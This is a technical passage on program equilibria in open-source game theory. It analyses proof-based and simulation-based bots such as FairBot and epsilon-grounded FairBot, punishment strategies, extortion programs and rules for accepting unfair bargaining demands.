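| FairBot | 3.00 | 0.12 | 2.88 |
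| PrudentBot | 3.12 | 0.24 | 2.88 |
| DefectBot | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |

PrudentBot makes up for its larger deduction for analysis by exploiting the occasional CooperateBot, which keeps CooperateBot rare. Each designer gets 2.88, the same as if both had submitted FairBot. However, a designer who uses this mixture gives up the no-profit guarantee. DefectBot gets 1.24 against the mixture, more than the Nash payoff of 1, while the mixture gets only 0.94 even before the deduction. To keep the guarantee, a designer has to submit FairBot or PrudentBot every time and accept the deduction.

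### Other definitions of FairBot

Some recent work tries to simplify the logic. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, defines a FairBot using Payor's lemma instead of Löb's theorem:

```
Payor's lemma:   if PA proves ( □(□x → x) → x ), then PA proves x
```

To apply the lemma to a group of programs, we let x be the statement that all of them cooperate, and each program cooperates if it can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". If that proof exists, every program finds it and cooperates, so x is true. This implication is the condition the lemma requires, so PA proves x. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this argument takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

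With two players, the new FairBot cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, then the opponent cooperates". With no limit on the search, it cooperates with exactly the same opponents as the original FairBot, so the two have the same guarantee. The new definition could still be useful for programs that reason with probabilities. According to *Payor’s Lemma*, an encyclopedia entry on the same forum, the lemma may extend to that case in a way Löb's theorem doesn't.

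A more radical proposal is to remove the "otherwise" branch, which requires the designer to choose when the program gives up. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, by transhumanist_atom_understander, considers a program that searches for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and acts on whichever it finds first. The first version behaves like FairBot when it cooperates, but it could find a proof of "I should defect" only if the proof system were inconsistent, so it runs forever against DefectBot.

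A designer who wants the no-profit guarantee uses the "otherwise" branch to play σ1\* when the program finds no proof. If the program never finishes, the rules of the game determine its move. The guarantee still holds if those rules assign it an equilibrium strategy, as they can in Rubinstein's version of the program game, but other rules may assign it an action that opponents can exploit.

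## Leaving the default on the result of a simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, so a proof search may fail against such an opponent. Running the network is much easier. A simulation-based program therefore runs the opponent, giving it the program's own code as input, and responds to the opponent's move.

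The simplest design copies the simulated move, but two copies of it would run each other forever, like Howard's forecasting programs.

### ε-grounded FairBot

*Robust program equilibrium* solves the problem by making the program cooperate now and then without looking:

```
with probability ε:   cooperate
otherwise:            run the opponent against this program and play the move it returns
```

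Suppose two copies of this program, ε-grounded FairBot, meet. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, but each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chance of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.1, only about one chain in 200 reaches 50 simulations. The last run cooperates, and each run above it copies the move of the run below. Both programs therefore cooperate with certainty and get 3 each.

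The program responds only to what the opponent does, so an extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, except when the ε clause applies against DefectBot. The opponent receives the same input in the simulation and the real match, so it can't choose to cooperate in the first and defect in the second. If it randomizes, however, its two moves are separate draws and may differ.

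### Why the program doesn't start from defection

The program's ground move is the move it plays without simulating its opponent. A designer who wants a Nash default might prefer to defect on this move too. This table compares cooperating and defecting as ground moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its figures, and any others in this section not attributed to an author, are calculated directly from the payoff matrices and are not published results.

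| Ground move | Against its own copy | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Security floor | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1 − ε, 1 + 4ε | 3, 3 | 1 − ε | just under 5ε |
| Defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 + 2ε, 3 − 3ε | 1 | 0 |

If the ground move is defection, the program never cooperates more often than its opponent, so its payoff floor is exactly 1. But when two copies play each other, each simulation in the chain repeats the defection below it, and both copies get 1. Simulation was meant to let copies cooperate, and to get that cooperation the designer has to accept a floor below 1.

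If the two designers choose different versions, the outcome depends on which program's ε clause ends the chain of simulations. For small ε, both programs cooperate about half the time and get a payoff of about 2.25 each.

### The price of the ground move

Let q be the probability that the opponent cooperates against the program. The program then cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q, and the payoff formula for the Prisoner's Dilemma gives

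```
program's payoff:    1 + 3q − q² − ε(1 − q²)
opponent's payoff:   1 + 3q − q² + ε(1 − q)(4 − q)
```

A constant defector has q = 0, so it gets 1 + 4ε and leaves the program with 1 − ε, which is the most harm an opponent can do in this game. The leak is larger when the opponent cooperates slightly more often, because the program copies some of that cooperation and the opponent's own payoff rises. The leak can grow until the program's payoff reaches 1, which happens at q of about ε/3 for small ε.

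Subtracting the two lines shows that the opponent's payoff exceeds the program's by 5ε(1 − q). If the program's payoff is just below 1, the opponent's is therefore just below 1 + 5ε(1 − q), and the leak is slightly less than 5ε.

| ε | DefectBot's payoff | Program's payoff against DefectBot | Leak | Average simulations per program against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
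| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 99 |

An opponent that only tries to get a high payoff has no reason to exploit the leak as long as ε is small. With ε = 0.1, it can get 1.48 while holding the program's payoff just below 1, or it can cooperate and get 3.

Full cooperation is the opponent's best reply only if ε ≤ 1/3. If ε is 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. An opponent that can't randomize gets 3 by cooperating and 1 + 4ε by defecting, so cooperating is its best reply only if ε ≤ 1/2.

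These limits depend on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, and with that payoff two copies form a program equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. In that matrix, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so randomizing gives the opponent no extra advantage.

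### A small ε doesn't ensure a high floor

The floor of 1 − ε also depends on the payoffs. If a program that cooperates with a defector gets −10 instead of 0, mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium, and a program that always defects still gets at least 1.

Now let ε approach 0, so that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates almost exactly as often as its opponent. Both players then get

```
3q² + (5 − 10)·q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 − 7q + 9q²
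```

Both players' expected payoff is lowest at q = 7/18, where each gets −13/36, or about −0.36. The opponent's move in the simulation is drawn separately from its move in the real match. At this q, the simulated opponent cooperates and the real one defects in about 24% of matches, and the program loses 10 points in each of them.

The opponent doesn't profit from this, since it also gets −0.36. The leak in this game is only 4ε, which a constant defector achieves. So a reviewer who checked only the leak would approve a program whose floor is 1.36 points below the Nash payoff. Using defection as the ground move doesn't help, because that program also copies a random draw when ε is small.

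For general payoffs T, R, P and S, the floor approaches P as ε shrinks only if S + T ≥ 2P. The usual payoffs meet this condition, since 0 + 5 is more than 2, but with S = −10 the sum is −5 and the condition fails.

### Tit for tat in a single match

*Robust program equilibrium* compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε clause corresponds to the first round, and the simulated move corresponds to the opponent's previous move.

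The payoffs match exactly if the repeated game ends with probability ε after each round. With ε = 0.1, the game lasts ten rounds on average. A constant defector playing against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Its average total is 14, and tit for tat's is 9. Dividing by ten gives 1.4 and 0.9 per round, the same payoffs that DefectBot and ε-grounded FairBot get.

The same method turns other strategies for repeated games into programs, which Oesterheld calls ε-grounded πBots, where π is the strategy. With probability ε, the program plays the strategy's opening move. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and responds as the strategy would if the opponent had made the simulated move in the previous round.

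*Robust program equilibrium* proves that these programs inherit properties of the strategy they come from. One of these properties, as Oesterheld explains to Filan, is exploitability, which here means how much more the opponent can get than the player using the strategy. A πBot has the same exploitability as its strategy, so a designer can use existing results about repeated games.

Tit for tat has an exploitability of 5ε in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so no opponent gets more than 5ε above the program's payoff. An opponent that holds the program below 1 therefore gets less than 1 + 5ε. In a symmetric game like this one, low exploitability implies a small leak, but it doesn't imply a high floor, because both players can do badly together, as they do in the game with a payoff of −10.

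The inheritance result covers only strategies that depend solely on the opponent's last move. Filan mentions "win-stay, lose-switch", which also depends on the player's own last move, and "grim trigger", which defects forever once the opponent has defected. Either one would need more simulations than an ε-grounded πBot can run.

### Punishing and falling back

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copying a defection is the same as playing the Nash default. In other games, the designer has to choose what the program does when the simulation returns the wrong move. Filan suggests either punishing the opponent or playing something that is acceptable whatever the opponent does.

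This choice matters a lot in Chicken. The earlier program targets mutual swerving and defaults to the half-and-half mixture, which is worth 2 to each player. Its proof-based version has no leak. Its simulation-based version swerves with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, swerves if the opponent swerves, and plays the default if the opponent dares.

When ε is close to 0 and the opponent swerves slightly less than half the time, the simulation returns a swerve about half the time, so the program swerves in about three quarters of matches. The program gets just under 2 and the opponent gets almost 2.75, so the leak is about 0.75. It doesn't disappear as ε shrinks, because it comes from the opponent's randomness and not the ground move.

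| Response when the simulated opponent dares | Floor as ε approaches 0 | Leak as ε approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Play the half-and-half default | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Dare | 0 | 0 |

If the program dares in response, it swerves as often as its opponent and both get the same payoff, which removes the leak. But an opponent that always dares then leaves the program with almost nothing.

Oesterheld also mentions the option of being slightly more cooperative than the opponent in the hope of reaching a better outcome together. He thinks this may make sense in games with several ways to cooperate that divide the gains differently.

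### Using predictions instead of a single run

A program with access to the opponent's probability of cooperating wouldn't have to copy a random draw. To provide this access, some writers assume a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can also query it.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post, describes NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than it expects from its opponent. (Other writers use the name for ε-grounded FairBot with such an oracle.) Two NicerBots raise each other to full cooperation, but the post notes that NicerBot isn't a best reply to itself. An opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − ε, still get full cooperation, and earn 3 + 2ε. ε-grounded FairBot avoids this for small ε because its extra cooperation, ε(1 − q), falls to zero as the opponent approaches full cooperation.

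The post's proposal, ProbabilisticFairBot, receives a sequence that starts with a sample of the opponent's move, followed by the opponent's prediction of the program's move, the program's prediction within that prediction, and so on. It copies the first item, or cooperates if the sequence is empty. An empty sequence has probability zero, so cooperating in that case doesn't lower its payoff. The program cooperates with its own copy and never cooperates more often than its opponent. With the usual payoffs, this gives it a floor of 1. But because it copies a random sample, its floor drops to −0.36 if the payoff for cooperating with a defector is −10.

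A commenter on the post doubts that real programs could work this way, since they would have to produce the predictions themselves. An opponent could also imitate ProbabilisticFairBot on every finite sequence and defect on infinite ones. The commenter argues that the programs would need proofs about each other to rule this out, and that they might as well then use those proofs to cooperate directly.

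### Run time

With ordinary simulation, a smaller leak requires a longer run time. Against its own copy, each ε-grounded FairBot needs (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, so halving ε halves the leak but roughly doubles the number of simulations. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, another forum post, lists long run times among the program's weaknesses.

Filan finds the repeated calls wasteful because two copies call each other many times to reach an answer that was obvious from the start. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests a compiler that recognizes the pattern. The compiler could draw the length of the chain at random, take the ground move at its end, and apply each program's response the right number of times, without running the programs. Because ε-grounded FairBot's response is always to copy, the compiler could return "cooperate" immediately. It would only have to recognize a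 few common patterns, which is easier than searching for proofs in general.

### Meeting proof-based programs

One designer may write a program that simulates its opponent, while the other writes one that looks for proofs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld finds that programs built on these different principles mostly cooperate with each other.

The easiest case is CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move, so it cooperates whenever CIMCIC does. CIMCIC can prove this directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code, so both cooperate.

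To cooperate, DUPOC needs a proof that its opponent, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates. If such a proof exists, DUPOC cooperates, and then ε-grounded FairBot does too. So if the opponent's cooperation is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

The program in these proofs randomizes, so Oesterheld treats the random numbers as a string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/16, the program cooperates outright when the first four bits are all 0. A proof then only has to consider two cases, strings that begin with four zeros and strings that don't.

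The original PrudentBot defects against ε-grounded FairBot because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot then gets 1 + 4ε. Oesterheld's modified version accepts any opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ ≤ 1 − ε, so when ε = 0.1, θ can be at most 0.9.

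With that change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium, provided ε is within the limit set by the payoffs. CliqueBot is still incompatible with all of them. The proof-based programs still have zero leak in these matches, but a designer who submits ε-grounded FairBot still has the leak from its ground move.

### Cooperating with CooperateBot

ε-grounded FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot, where PrudentBot gets 5. Filan considers this a drawback, as Barasz and colleagues did for the original FairBot. Oesterheld replies that it depends on who wrote the opponent. A sophisticated designer might choose at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that checks behaviour against that second program, and so on. Anyone who defects against CooperateBot then loses the cooperation of the next program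 in the series.

In an actual tournament, Oesterheld would expect a CooperateBot to be a mistake and would try to exploit it. He guesses that perhaps 30% of entries don't work. Such opponents are hard to identify in a principled way. It would help to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, but it isn't clear how to simulate the opponent against "a version of me that defects". A designer can add tests for particular cases, such as opponents that never read their input, but Oesterheld regards these as tricks.

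### Several opponents

With three players, a program would naturally simulate both of its opponents, and the argument for halting then fails. Each program starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε, so the number of running programs tends to grow whenever ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine for ε = 0.1. In general, programs of this type are certain to halt only if each starts no more than one simulation on average.

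In some games one simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 point to everyone's payoff, and each defector keeps 2 points. A program can cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise pick one opponent at random, run it, and copy its move. If the other two players use this program and player 1 defects with probability q, each of them defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), partly by copying player 1 and partly by copying each other. On average, player 1 gains q from its own defection and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) from theirs, so it doesn't benefit from defecting if ε ≤ 1/3.

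The programs don't have to identify who defected first in this game, because defection punishes everyone. They do have to in another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, where players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or keep 8, and player 1 can transfer 3 points from either of them to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3. Player 1 can't tell whom to punish, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no arrangement with a single simulation sustains cooperation here.

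Their solution makes all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and it passes a shortened version of that sequence to every program it runs. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence starts 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The program works as follows:

1. It finds the first number below ε, which is the third, so two rounds precede the real match.
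2. It runs every player's program, including its own, on the sequence starting at 0.04. Each plays its opening move immediately.
3. It runs every program again on the sequence starting at 0.35. Each program works out the opening moves for itself and responds to them.
4. It responds to both rounds, and this response is its move in the real match.

Every call removes at least one number, so calls in this example can nest at most two levels deep. A program can now run several opponents, look back over many rounds, and use strategies such as grim trigger.

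The number of calls still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For small ε the average run time is infinite, even though every match ends. But most of the calls are duplicates. If the program stores and reuses each result, the average run time becomes finite, and it grows only polynomially in 1/ε when the strategies are quick to compute.

### With shared randomness

The method works best if all players receive the same random sequence, such as one from a public source. They then simulate the same earlier rounds, and the program game behaves like a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. Some program equilibrium produces any given combination of payoffs that the players can jointly achieve, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit that player to.

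A player could try to avoid detection by using private random numbers. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a thief who picks one of 20 resources to steal at random, and the others can stop the theft only by guarding that one. The simulations therefore flag any move that depends on private randomness, so that the programs can punish it. This is awkward for a designer whose default is a mixed strategy, because the mixture has to use private randomness to keep an opponent from reading the result of the draw in the shared sequence.

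Filan also worries about how much the players must agree on. The folk theorem assumes that they all use the same ε and the same public source of random numbers, though many such sources exist. Programs with different values of ε still halt, but their interaction no longer corresponds to a repeated game.

The folk theorem is also about equilibria, so it doesn't imply the no-profit guarantee. In Chicken, suppose the program swerves as long as the opponent has swerved in every earlier round, and otherwise plays the half-and-half default. An opponent can swerve when the shared sequence gives few earlier rounds and dare when it gives many. If ε is small and the opponent sets the cutoff so that it swerves in slightly less than 60% of matches, the program gets just under 2 and the opponent about 2.6. The opponent would have got 3 by always swerving, but it has still harmed the program and earned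 more than the Nash payoff.

### Without shared randomness

Without a shared random sequence, each program uses its own random numbers, so the programs simulate different histories. One may simulate a defection and start punishing while another simulates only cooperation.

This does no harm in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, because a punishment works equally well whether or not other players join in. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games, which include their example with the transfers. In that example, a player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6.

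In other games, it can help if only one player simulates. In one of Cooper and colleagues' trust games, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. The base game's only equilibrium outcome is that player 1 keeps the money, with payoffs of 3 and 0. Suppose instead that player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 submits one that runs player 2's program twice and sends the money only if both runs return the $4. Cooper and colleagues show that this is a program equilibrium with payoffs of 4 and 2. Both programs halt because player 2's doesn't simulate anything.

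Keeping the money guarantees player 1 a payoff of 3, so this game also shows how much protection each additional simulation provides:

| Simulations before sending | Security floor | Leak | Player 2's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.69 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 0.17 | 2 |

With one simulation, player 2 does best by being greedy a quarter of the time. Two simulations are enough to make fairness the best reply, but a malicious opponent can still get 1.69 while holding player 1 just below 3. Player 1's shortfall shrinks by a quarter with each extra simulation but never reaches zero. A proof that player 2 always returns the money would eliminate it.

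Programs that learn about their opponents only by running them cannot reach some outcomes. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain cooperation.

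Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can defect three quarters of the time, using a part of the random sequence that makes the defection appear in either all or none of an opponent's simulated rounds. Each of the other pirates then detects it with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average against this response, and at least 10.66 however the others respond, more than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to all simulation-based programs that don't deliberately run forever. Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that programs that compare source code can reach the cooperative outcome, so simulation without shared randomness can't achieve everything that an exact text match can.

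## Holding the floor against threats and unfair demands

Some opponents will fail any test a program uses, so the designer has to decide how the program treats them. Most of the programs described so far fall back on the Nash move. Tennenholtz's folk theorem relies on a harsher response: the program plays whatever holds the opponent to the lowest payoff. The choice matters most against opponents programmed to make threats or demand an unfair share.

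### Nash reversion and minimax punishment

For two players, Tennenholtz's program amounts to this:

```
if the opponent's code is identical to my own code:
    play my part of the target outcome
else:
    play the strategy that holds the opponent to its security level
```

The text contains both players' parts of the target, and each copy plays its own player's part. A designer who submits any other program gets at most their security level, so if the target gives both players at least that much, neither gains by switching. No program equilibrium can give a player less than their security level, because that player's designer could switch to a program that always plays the maximin strategy. So the theorem covers every outcome that gives each player at least their security level, provided the players can produce it with independent mixed strategies.

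Economists already had a milder method for repeated games. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, had the players follow the target until someone deviates and then play a Nash equilibrium of the base game in every later round. This is Nash reversion. It supports every target that gives all players more than their Nash payoffs, as long as they care enough about later rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 once and 1 from then on, instead of 3 in every round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, cooperating is at least as good when

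```
3/(1 − δ)  ≥  5 + δ/(1 − δ),     that is,  δ ≥ 1/2
```

In a program game, the response comes in the same match, so patience doesn't matter. The one-match counterpart of Nash reversion is a proof-based program that plays its part of a target outcome if it can prove the opponent will play its part, and plays σ1\* otherwise.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) compares the two kinds of punishment. Every equilibrium gives each player at least their security level, so minimax punishment supports all the outcomes that Nash reversion does and often more. For example, when two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, Nash reversion can't sustain the outcome in which one firm leads and the other follows, because the follower earns less than it would in equilibrium.

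Some of the additional outcomes are bad for everyone. One of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples has these payoffs:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player does better with C than with D whatever the other does, and both do best when both play C, so Nash reversion cannot improve the outcome. But a player who plays D holds the other to 0, so minimax punishment can sustain any outcome worth at least 0 to each. For example, two copies of Tennenholtz's program might each play C three quarters of the time. Both players then get 0.125 instead of 1, and neither designer gains by submitting a different program.

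### What punishment costs the punisher

In the same game, a player who punishes gives up 3 points, going from 1 to −2, to take 1 point from the opponent. For each response in three games, the table shows the most an opponent can get against it, what the program gets if the opponent takes that payoff, and the least the program can get.

| Game | Response | Most the opponent can get | Program's payoff then | Program's lowest payoff |
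|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect (Nash and minimax) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | Nash: half Dare, half Swerve | 2 | 0.5 or 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | Minimax: Dare | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Fudenberg and Maskin's game | Nash: C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fudenberg and Maskin's game | Minimax: D | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Punishing can even benefit the punisher, as it does in Chicken if the opponent swerves, but the designer can't count on the opponent swerving. If two designers submit Tennenholtz's program for Chicken and one of them types an extra space, both programs dare and both players get 0. If the programs responded with the half-and-half mixture instead, the same error would leave each player with 2.

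Minimax punishment caps the opponent at its security level, which is never more than its Nash payoff, so it satisfies the no-profit guarantee at least as well as the Nash move does. A reviewer who checks only whether the opponent profits won't notice the difference between the two. The drawback of minimax punishment is that it can lower the program's own payoff when a match goes wrong.

In repeated games, a threat to punish must also be credible when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. A player who has promised to punish forever may prefer not to once the other player deviates. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this for two players by having both minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the target, restarting the count if either stops early. Programs don't need this scheme because they carry out whatever their code specifies. The designer decides before the match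 whether the punishment is worth the lost payoff, and can't reconsider once it starts.

In another of their examples, three players each choose one of two actions, and everyone gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, but they get 0 as well. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that if the game is repeated and the players discount the future at all, every equilibrium with credible threats gives each player at least 1/4 on average, however patient they are. In the program game, by contrast, three copies of Tennenholtz's program can sustain an outcome worth 0 to everyone.

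### An extorter

An extorter can use the same kind of punishment to take payoffs from others. Add to the Prisoner's Dilemma an action, wreck (W), that gives both players −2 whoever plays it:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D | Player 2 plays W |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays W** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

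Mutual defection is still an equilibrium worth (1, 1). Mutual wrecking is also an equilibrium, since neither player can do better by switching alone, but no designer would want that as a default. The new action lowers each player's security level from 1 to −2.

Now suppose player 2 submits this program:

```
if the opponent always cooperates:   defect
otherwise:                           wreck
```

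If player 1 sees this program before submitting their own, their best reply is CooperateBot, which gets 0 instead of −2, while the extorter gets 5. The two programs form a program equilibrium, and Tennenholtz's theorem covers it because 0 is more than player 1's security level of −2. Nash reversion couldn't sustain it because 0 is less than player 1's Nash payoff.

If player 1 has submitted DefectBot, the Nash default, both players get −2. The extorter could have had 1 by defecting, so it loses 3 points by carrying out its threat. An opponent that knows it will meet the Nash default has no reason to submit the extorter's program. But if the opponent has already submitted it, player 1 still loses 3 points. No other program has a higher floor in this game, since any opponent can wreck.

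Whether anyone submits such a program depends on what most designers do. Suppose a share r of them give in and the rest submit DefectBot. The extorter expects 5r − 2(1 − r), compared with the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Extortion therefore pays if

```
7r − 2 > 1,     that is,  r > 3/7
```

If the alternative is mutual cooperation, worth 3, r must be above 5/7. A designer who refuses makes extortion slightly less attractive for everyone, but is only one of many and still loses 3 points in each encounter with an extorter.

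An extorter could avoid its own loss by defecting instead of wrecking against programs that won't give in. But its threat would then be empty, because a designer would get 1 by submitting DefectBot and 0 by submitting a program that gives in. For the threat to work, the extorter must wreck even when wrecking has become pointless.

People who make threats usually have to build a reputation for carrying them out. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long repeated game between two players, even a tiny chance that a player is "crazy" and will punish regardless can sustain approximately any outcome that gives both more than their security levels. The outcome depends on the kind of craziness the players suspect. In a program game, neither an extorter nor a designer who refuses needs a reputation, because each side's program can read the other's code, including the extorter's threat and the default's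 rule of never giving in.

### Who commits first

Threats work best against programs that adapt. Suppose two programs divide ten dollars, and each demands a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the demands add up to at most 10, each program gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

A program that maximizes its payoff after reading the opponent's code can be exploited by an opponent that makes a fixed, unfair demand. Suppose two copies of the maximizer settle on 5 each. If one designer replaces their copy with the single line "return 9", the remaining maximizer calculates that its best response is to demand 1, so it gets 1 and the one-line program gets 9.

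| Payoffs | Against "return 9" | Against "return 5" | Against the maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Return 9"** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **"Return 5"** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Maximizer** | 1, 9 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Both designers submit their programs at the same time, but a program that ignores its input in effect commits first, and one that responds to what it reads moves second. In this game, committing first is an advantage unless the other side does the same, because two programs that return 9 get nothing.

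"Return 5" and "return 9" are both equilibrium strategies, the second when matched with a demand of 1. An opponent that holds either program below the amount it demands gets nothing, so both have the strict no-profit guarantee, each relative to its own equilibrium. When every division of the money is an equilibrium, a designer can't use the guarantee to tell a firm defence from an aggressive demand. The designer has to bring in some idea of what is fair.

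There is also a case for taking the 1. If an opponent demands 9 for reasons unrelated to how anyone would respond, refusing doesn't change its behaviour and only loses a dollar. But if the other designer chose 9 because maximizers give in, a policy of refusing removes the reason for choosing it. The code is "return 9" in both cases, so the program can't tell them apart from the code alone, and its designer has to choose a policy in advance.

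### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A program that refuses every unfair demand loses gains from cooperation when the other side honestly disagrees about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looks for a policy between refusing and giving in. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 12 and mutual defection gives each 8. An opponent proposes to defect in one round while the program cooperates in all four, which would give the program 9 and the opponent 14. The program does better by accepting than by mutual defection, but if it accepts, everyone who reads its code will make the same offer.

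Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than the fair payoff only if the opponent also ends up with less than its fair payoff. If bargaining fails, the same rule applies with the Nash payoffs in place of the fair ones. This applies the strict no-profit guarantee twice and leaves room for compromises between the two levels. If one player considers (12, 12) fair and the other considers (11, 13) fair, the first can accept (10, 11), because the opponent gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing to the equal split. Both players get less than in either fair outcome but more than at (8, 8). A program can hold a list of such compromises, each worse for both sides than the one before, and play the Nash move at the end of the list.

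A reply to the post suggests a less wasteful arrangement in which each player gets what the other thinks that player deserves. In the example, this gives (11, 12). But the opponent gets 12 whether it claims (11, 13) or agrees to (12, 12), so it can make the program lose a point without losing anything itself. This arrangement meets only the weaker form of the no-profit guarantee. Yudkowsky's version meets the strict form because it leaves the opponent at least slightly worse off for every unfair claim.

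Another reader reached the same goal with probabilities. The program accepts (11, 13) with probability 80% and otherwise returns to the Nash payoffs of 8. The opponent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly what the equal split would have given it, and the program expects 10.4. In general, the program should accept with a probability just below

```
(opponent's fair payoff − u2*) / (payoff the opponent demands − u2*)
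```

*Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post, restates a version from Yudkowsky's fiction in which two people divide ten dollars. One proposes a split, the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. If $5 is fair and the proposer wants to keep $6, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer's expected payoff is then just under $5, slightly less than a fair split would give. If the proposer demands $7, the responder accepts with a probability somewhat further below 5/7, so that larger demands earn slightly less than smaller ones.

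The table uses the exact fractions. Its last column is the average amount that the two players together lose through refusals.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

The responder would get 4 by always accepting a demand of 6, so the rule gets it 0.67 less on average in a single match. The rule also rejects the deal one time in six when the proposer honestly believes 6 is fair. But against a proposer whose demand is already fixed, it does better than refusing outright, which gets nothing. The same method works in the simultaneous version of the game. A program that can prove its opponent demands 9 can demand 1 with probability just under 5/9 and 5 otherwise. It gets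 about 0.56 instead of 0, and the opponent gets just under 5.

The proposer has to believe the stated probabilities. The post's writer told his employer how likely he was to stay after each possible performance rating, including a 90% chance of staying after an average one. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. His employer had to take the roll on trust, though he had offered a way to verify it. In a program game, the opponent can read the probabilities in the code.

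Other designers can undermine the rule by being too generous. Suppose 10% of responders accept anything and the rest use the exact fractions above. A proposer who demands 9 then expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4, which is more than the 5 from a fair demand. To prevent this, the other 90% must accept a demand of 9 less than 51% of the time instead of 56%. In the discussion of his post, Yudkowsky similarly says the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable players don't make unfair demands worthwhile.

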